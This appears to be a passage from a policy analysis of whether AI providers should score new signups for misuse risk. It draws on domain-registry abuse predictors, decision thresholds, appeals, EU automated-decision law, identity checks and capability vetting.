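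Signup data might seem more valuable where monitoring has gaps. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. A filter may still be able to check each request as it passes, but the provider can't review a suspicious conversation later or compare this week's requests with last month's. This is why Anthropic generally requires members of its cyber programme to let it keep their data.

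A signup score doesn't fill this gap very well. Customers with zero-retention contracts are mostly established organisations, which would get good scores. The likely threats are a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key, and the organisation's signup details contain no information about either.

Cloud platforms cause a different problem, because the model's developer may see neither the prompts nor the customer's details, as on Amazon Bedrock, for example. Anthropic found that networks of fraudulent accounts spread their traffic over its own API and other companies' clouds. If half of a network's accounts are with Anthropic and half with a cloud company, each company sees only half of the cluster. To see the whole network, they would have to share payment or contact details, or at least coded versions of them.

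### Which misuse the domain evidence covers

The evidence on domains and fake accounts supports signup screening to different degrees for different kinds of misuse:

| Misuse | Accounts needed | Most revealing evidence | Does the domain evidence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Hundreds or thousands | Links between accounts and patterns in their requests | Yes |
| Unauthorised resale | Often many | Links between accounts | To the reseller, but not its customers |
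| Scams and influence operations | A few or many | Requests over time | Partly |
| Break-ins | One or a few | Requests, and evidence from victims | Very little |
| Dangerous biology | One | The request | Very little |

People who register in bulk are bad at making every registration look different, and a predictor can exploit this until they improve. That finding carries over to AI accounts, but even in the first row, the registries' error rates don't, so an AI provider would have to measure its own recall and false positive rate.

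Bulk and single-account misuse overlap, however, because individuals often get their access from people who work in bulk. The orthopoxvirus customer used a reseller, and the attacker in South Korea probably did too. If a bulk predictor had led Anthropic to close the reseller's account on its first day, the customer could not have written the grant application from that account, even though Anthropic knew nothing about that person. Individual misusers may also return after a ban, and they may leave the same kinds of links as people who buy in bulk. OpenAI reported that one influence operation, probably of Russian origin, had returned.

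This is a good reason to value bulk screening more highly, since it may prevent some severe misuse that it can't identify. But a score is still no better at judging a stranger who opens one account directly. A customer who loses one reseller can also find another, and because a single account can serve a dozen people, a reseller can stay in business by getting only a few accounts past the checks.

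Anthropic and OpenAI could test how much this matters by counting how many of their severe cases came through accounts that shared signup details with a known reseller. If most did, a bulk predictor would be a useful indirect defence against lone attackers, at least until the resellers adapted.

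## What should follow a flag, when some flags are wrong?

After flagging a new user, a provider still has to decide what to do. Similarly, the DNS Abuse Institute notes that a registry that detects a suspicious domain name could do nothing, delete the name, or choose something in between. Even a weak prediction can be useful if the response is mild enough that mistakes do little damage.

### From closer monitoring to refusal

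An AI provider has at least six options, listed here roughly from mild to severe:

| Response | What an innocent user loses | What it does to a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Some privacy | Brings detection forward |
| Lower limits | Little, except for heavy users | Forces a bulk misuser to open more accounts |
| Step-up check | A few minutes, or access if they can't pass | Stops those without a usable identity |
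| Withheld capabilities | Some functions, such as security work | Blocks the most dangerous uses |
| Human review before access | Hours or days of waiting | Depends on what evidence the reviewer can get |
| Refusal | The whole service | Forces them to try again or go elsewhere |

Closer monitoring suits weak flags, because an innocent user may never notice it. It isn't harmless, though, since staff may read the private conversations of someone flagged for signing up through a VPN.

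Lower limits work best against bulk misuse. The three companies whose distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account. With a limit of 67 exchanges per account, they would have needed about 240,000 accounts instead of 24,000 for the same number of exchanges. Many ordinary users would hardly notice such a limit in their first week, but it would not stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

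A provider can also lift a limit after a few weeks of ordinary use. The provider should consider the account's use and not just its age, because misusers keep dormant accounts in reserve.

### What registries do with a suspicious name

When its prediction system flags a registration, the .eu registry, EURid, lets the sale go through but stops the name from working. EURid normally activates a new name at once by adding it to the central list that other computers use to find .eu addresses. For a flagged name, it delays activation and asks the registrant to validate their details, according to Janssen's *.eu, .ευ & .ею and DNS Abuse* (2023). TPP Wholesale, which sells .eu names, says EURid makes the final decision. EURid's *Data Quality* explains that if the registrant doesn't verify the details in time, EURid withdraws the name and anyone can register it.

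EURid used to do this in the opposite order. In 2016, it gave suspected registrants three days to provide evidence before suspending a name. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2017)725* (2017) reports that EURid checked over 18,000 names that year, suspended over 9,000 and withdrew over 1,000. A phisher can do a lot of harm in three days, so suspending first should prevent more of it. But it also suspends the domain of every wrongly flagged customer, including those who would have met the deadline.

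Janssen describes a false alarm as "a little extra effort" for the registrant. That is a fair description for someone with a suitable ID and no deadline, but less so for someone opening a shop that afternoon or living in a country where some of EURid's verification methods aren't available.

Some registrars let a suspicious name go live while it waits for review, so criminals can use it in the meantime, for example over a weekend. Others don't register the name until someone has reviewed it, which frustrates honest customers. The DNS Abuse Institute prefers to register the name but suspend it until the review is complete, so that no other buyer can take it and a criminal can't use it. The nearest AI equivalent is an account that opens immediately but can't do certain things until its owner passes a check.

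In Poland, CERT Polska's analysts review every BadDomains flag before anyone blocks the name. Seweryn and colleagues report that an automatic system first visits the site and collects any evidence of phishing, which helps the analysts get through large batches. The workload is small, since BadDomains flagged 153 names in its last 110 days of published results, or between one and two a day.

An AI provider would find this hard to copy. In the earlier example of 10 million signups, the predictor flagged about 36,000 people. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 6,000 hours, which a large company could manage. The bigger problem is that someone reviewing a brand-new AI account would see only the details the predictor had already scored, whereas a Polish analyst can look for a fake bank page. Human review becomes much more useful once the account has sent some requests.

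### How likely must misuse be?

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on how likely the flagged user is to be a misuser, and on what the response does to each kind of person. Call the probability of misuse p. Let B be the benefit of acting on a misuser and C the cost of acting on an innocent user, in the same units. Acting is worthwhile on average if the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost:

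p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the provider should act if:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose refusing an innocent user does 1 unit of harm, and a misuser would do 100. Suppose also that monitoring would prevent 60 of those 100 units without a refusal, and that half of the remaining 40 would occur on another service if the misuser were refused. Refusal then prevents 20 units of harm, so B is 20.

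A step-up check costs innocent people less on average. If 4% of them can't pass and lose access, and the rest lose a few minutes worth 0.01 units, C is about 0.05. If half of the misusers fail the check or give up, B is 10. For every 1,000 flagged users, of whom 2% are misusers, the two responses compare as follows:

| Response | C | B | Act if p is above | Benefit | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
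| Refusal | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 400 | 980 | −580 |
| Step-up check | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5% | 200 | 49 | +151 |

So a 2% chance of misuse justifies the check but not refusal. If one signup in 10,000 belonged to a misuser, a flag as strong as PREDATOR's would indicate about that chance.

Refusal is better than doing nothing once p passes 4.8%, but with these numbers it is better than an ID check only once p reaches about 8.7%. Between those two values, the provider would do more good by asking for ID.

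The threshold applies to each person's probability of misuse, not to the average across everyone flagged. A group with 2% misusers might include some people with a 10% chance of misuse and many with a 0.2% chance. To treat them differently, the provider needs a score that rises with risk. Among the names RegCheck flagged in late 2022, its score didn't rise with risk, so SIDN couldn't have used it to reserve harsher responses for riskier names.

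All these values are invented, and B is especially hard to estimate for rare disasters. If refusing one misuser prevented 20,000 units of harm instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 0.005%. That is below the base rate of 0.01%, so the formula would justify refusing every new user, flagged or not. A provider in that position should look for a response that does less harm to legitimate users, such as withholding only the capability that makes the disaster possible.

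### Who pays for the mistakes

An average loss of 0.05 covers very different outcomes, because most innocent users lose only minutes while a few lose access to the service. Anthropic accepts only original, physical, government-issued photo ID. It rejects mobile driving licences, temporary paper IDs and student cards, so someone whose passport is away for renewal may have no acceptable ID.

If 30% of the innocent people in some group lack an acceptable ID, C is about 0.31 for that group and the threshold for a check rises to 3%. A 2% flag then no longer justifies the check, unless the provider offers another way to pass.

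One registrar told the DNS Abuse Institute that much of its abuse came from countries where it neither operated nor advertised, so it stopped serving customers there. Other registrars blocked registrations from the network addresses of VPNs and cloud companies, and reported less fraud and abuse. These rules also shut out every honest customer who lives in those countries or connects through those networks. Asking for identification instead can also exclude people, because someone who uses a VPN for privacy may be unusually reluctant to send a company a passport scan, even if most customers would find the request minor.

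Security and biology researchers have a different problem, because their ordinary work involves the subjects that worry providers most. A flag that removes only the riskiest capabilities would hardly affect most people, but these researchers might lose the capabilities they wanted an account for.

If one company wrongly flags someone, its competitors are likely to do the same, because they will see the same VPN and unusual address. Sharing data could make this worse. Janssen suggests that registries could pool registrants' details as one-way hashes, codes that are hard to turn back into names. This would protect the names, but if one registry had wrongly labelled someone, the others would still find a match.

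Two threads on OpenAI's forum give an idea of what users can lose when they are banned by mistake. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25*, a user describes losing several days of study and personal projects and getting no response to an appeal. A reply in *Account Deactivated* acknowledged that a "known issue" had led to some wrongful deactivations. A user banned because of a technical fault loses the same things as one banned because of a wrong prediction.

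Some honest people will leave rather than complete a check. In the week that Anthropic closed Claude to minors, several Hacker News users said they would cancel rather than verify their identity, according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026). A few complaints on one forum don't show how common this is.

### What appeals can correct

Appeals give wrongly flagged people a remedy, but the published figures are weak evidence of how many mistakes there are. In each half-year from late 2024 to mid-2026, users appealed between about 3% and 5% of Anthropic's bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, and 11% succeeded in the next half-year. The increase could mean more mistakes, more lenient reviewers, or more appeals from people with a good case.

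Users' appeals succeed much more often on other platforms. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* shows that the company, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of users' appeals. The Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, overturned decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three-quarters of its rulings, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. It ruled for the user in some of those cases because the platform hadn't sent it the content.

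These aren't fair benchmarks for Anthropic, because they include disputes about individual posts, which a reviewer can simply read. But they suggest that the outcome of an appeal depends heavily on who reviews it and what the company has to show them.

Someone refused at signup will find the decision especially hard to contest, because they don't have the months of ordinary requests that a long-standing user can point to. They can only prove their identity, which may not be what the provider doubts. But they also have less to lose, since they have no saved conversations or projects in the account. Anthropic reduces that loss for existing users by letting people banned under its usage policy log in to export their data.

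### Automated refusals under EU law

EU law may bar a provider from acting on a score alone. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

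The EU's Court of Justice addressed that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

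The court read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The prohibition has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which is hard to reconcile with a provider's wish to keep its signals secret. The GDPR's preamble does mention preventing fraud and keeping a service secure as purposes for which a law might authorise automated decisions.

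If an AI provider bought risk scores from a fraud-prevention company and refused everyone above a threshold, the arrangement would look much like SCHUFA's. A court would still have to decide whether losing access to an AI model affects someone as significantly as being refused a loan. It might for a freelance programmer who depends on the model, but probably wouldn't for someone who wants help with recipes. A lower limit in the first week is much less likely to count as a significant effect.

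Adding a human reviewer may not be enough. If reviewers approve almost every flag without looking at other evidence, a court could reasonably conclude that the score still determines the outcome. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a combination of automated tools and human review, but only in general terms, so it doesn't establish how much a reviewer contributes to any particular decision.

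The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that under the package Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EU governments then moved back towards the existing text, a shift EDRi welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus*.

Their April 2026 draft kept the prohibition, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It also clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would help providers that screen automatically. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has its own position, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital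 Omnibus*.

### The dispute over identity checks

Supporters of identity checks can argue that a check lets a provider ban a person instead of an account. Someone who loses an unverified account can open another with a new email address, but if the provider requires a passport, they need another person's passport, and that person's face as well if it asks for a selfie. This won't stop a well-organised criminal, but it makes it much harder to keep coming back.

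Checks can also benefit honest users. Without them, a provider would have to give a professional security tester the same restricted model as an anonymous stranger. A provider might also ban a user it already suspects if it had no way to check them. SC Media reported that Anthropic's spokesperson presented its ID requirement as an alternative to a ban.

Critics reply that every check creates another copy of personal data worth stealing. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, argues that stored IDs become "honey pots" for hackers, and that AI is making those hackers more capable. Some age-check systems pass on only a cryptographic proof that the user is old enough, but Kolas points out that someone still has to check the user's ID earlier in the process. People whose face scans leak can't change their faces the way they could change a password.

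Anthropic's arrangement moves this risk but doesn't remove it. A company called Persona collects and holds the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. A thief who broke into Anthropic's systems therefore wouldn't find the images stored there. But users also have to trust Persona, and SC Media notes that some people have criticised its data retention policies.

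Avis worries more broadly that voluntary credentials can quickly become mandatory. A provider that builds an ID system for a few suspicious accounts can later extend it to everyone at little extra cost, by choice or because a government insists.

The critics' case is strongest against checking everyone. In the units used earlier, checking all 10 million new users would do about 500,000 units of harm to innocent people and bring a benefit of 10,000. Checking only the 36,000 flagged users would do about 1,750 units of harm and bring a benefit of 7,000. The risk of a leak slightly weakens the case for checking flagged users but doesn't reverse it. If each stored ID had a 1% chance of leaking, and a leak did 2 units of harm to its owner, C would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 and the threshold from 0.5% to 0.7%.

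### Vetting requests for dangerous capabilities

A provider can avoid much of this guesswork by restricting a dangerous capability for everyone and vetting the people who ask for it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's tiers for security work both do this.

In the earlier example, 100,000 of the 10 million users asked for a model with fewer limits on security work, and 500 of them, or 0.5%, were misusers. That is the threshold for a step-up check, so checking every applicant would roughly break even without any prediction at signup. If the capability let each misuser do ten times as much harm, B would be 100 and the threshold would fall to 0.05%. Checking every applicant would then clearly be worthwhile, and the other 9.9 million users would not have to go through the check.

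Vetting also draws on better evidence, such as a record of past work, whereas a new user can't do much about having an email address that resembles a spammer's. Most people would probably also rather explain why they need a powerful tool than answer an unexplained suspicion.

Vetting has its own unfairness, however, because established firms can easily document their work, while a talented student or an independent researcher may not be able to. It also gives whoever runs it power over who can use the best models. When the US government insisted on approving customers for GPT-5.6, OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default", as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

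Vetting works only if the provider can separate the dangerous capability from the rest of the product. The provider can do this fairly well for developing attack tools, but not for writing friendly messages, which is most of what a romance scammer needs. Scams and distillation use the ordinary product, so for those a provider has to rely on monitoring and on links between accounts.

### How to run a fair trial

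A provider could test whether a signup score is worth using and harm few people in the process. It should first write down what it wants to predict, because a score that finds bulk accounts may be useless for finding dangerous individuals.

The AI company should then score new users without acting on the scores. *Abuse Prevention and Early Warning System* (Van Wesemael, 2019) reports that in October 2019, EURid's predictor was running on live .eu registrations without delaying any of them, with recall and precision of about 80%. Because the flagged names went live as usual, EURid could see what their owners did with them.

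The next step is to wait for labels. About 80% of phishing in .pl comes to light within five days, but a scam planned with an AI model may take months. The people who assign the labels shouldn't know the scores, which could bias their judgement. In EURid's earlier tests, 8,333 of 18,274 flags matched known abuse. Another 6,583 first counted as false alarms and later as correct, presumably after the human evaluation that Van Wesemael mentions. This change raised precision from 46% to 82%. If the reviewers knew that the system had flagged those names, some of the increase may reflect their trust in it.

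Once the provider starts acting on flags, it should choose some flagged users at random and treat them like unflagged users. It can then estimate from their behaviour what the other flagged users would have done. Suppose the true precision is 2%. Among 1,000 flagged users let through, about 20 would be misusers, and the provider could be fairly confident that the true figure was between 1% and 3%. With the thresholds above, that is enough to justify a check and rule out refusal. If the provider let only 100 through, it would find about two misusers, and the true figure could be anywhere from under 1% to about 7%.

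Letting those 20 misusers through is a real drawback, but they would have had the same access without the predictor. The provider can still monitor them as usual and require separate vetting for its most dangerous capabilities.

The provider can also use the random group to measure B and C instead of guessing them. Suppose it gives the remaining flagged users a step-up check. If 90% of the random group are ordinary, active customers a month later, but only 80% of the checked group are, the check has probably driven away about one honest user in nine. The provider can compare misuse in the two groups in the same way.

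Recall is harder to measure. In the example of 10 million signups, the predictor missed 300 misusers among almost 10 million unflagged people, so a random sample of 100,000 unflagged people would contain only about three misusers. The provider would have to rely on outside reports, such as those from victims, the police or other companies, and check what score each reported account had at signup.

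Finally, the provider should publish its error rates, including the false positive rates for different countries, VPN users and people who tried to verify themselves but couldn't. It shouldn't rely on overall accuracy. EURid's predictor was 99.33% accurate in October 2019 but, as Van Wesemael warns, it would have been 98.53% accurate if it had flagged nothing.

One trial isn't enough, because recall can collapse later, as it did for BadDomains. A provider that keeps letting a small random share of flagged users through would notice the drop as it happened.
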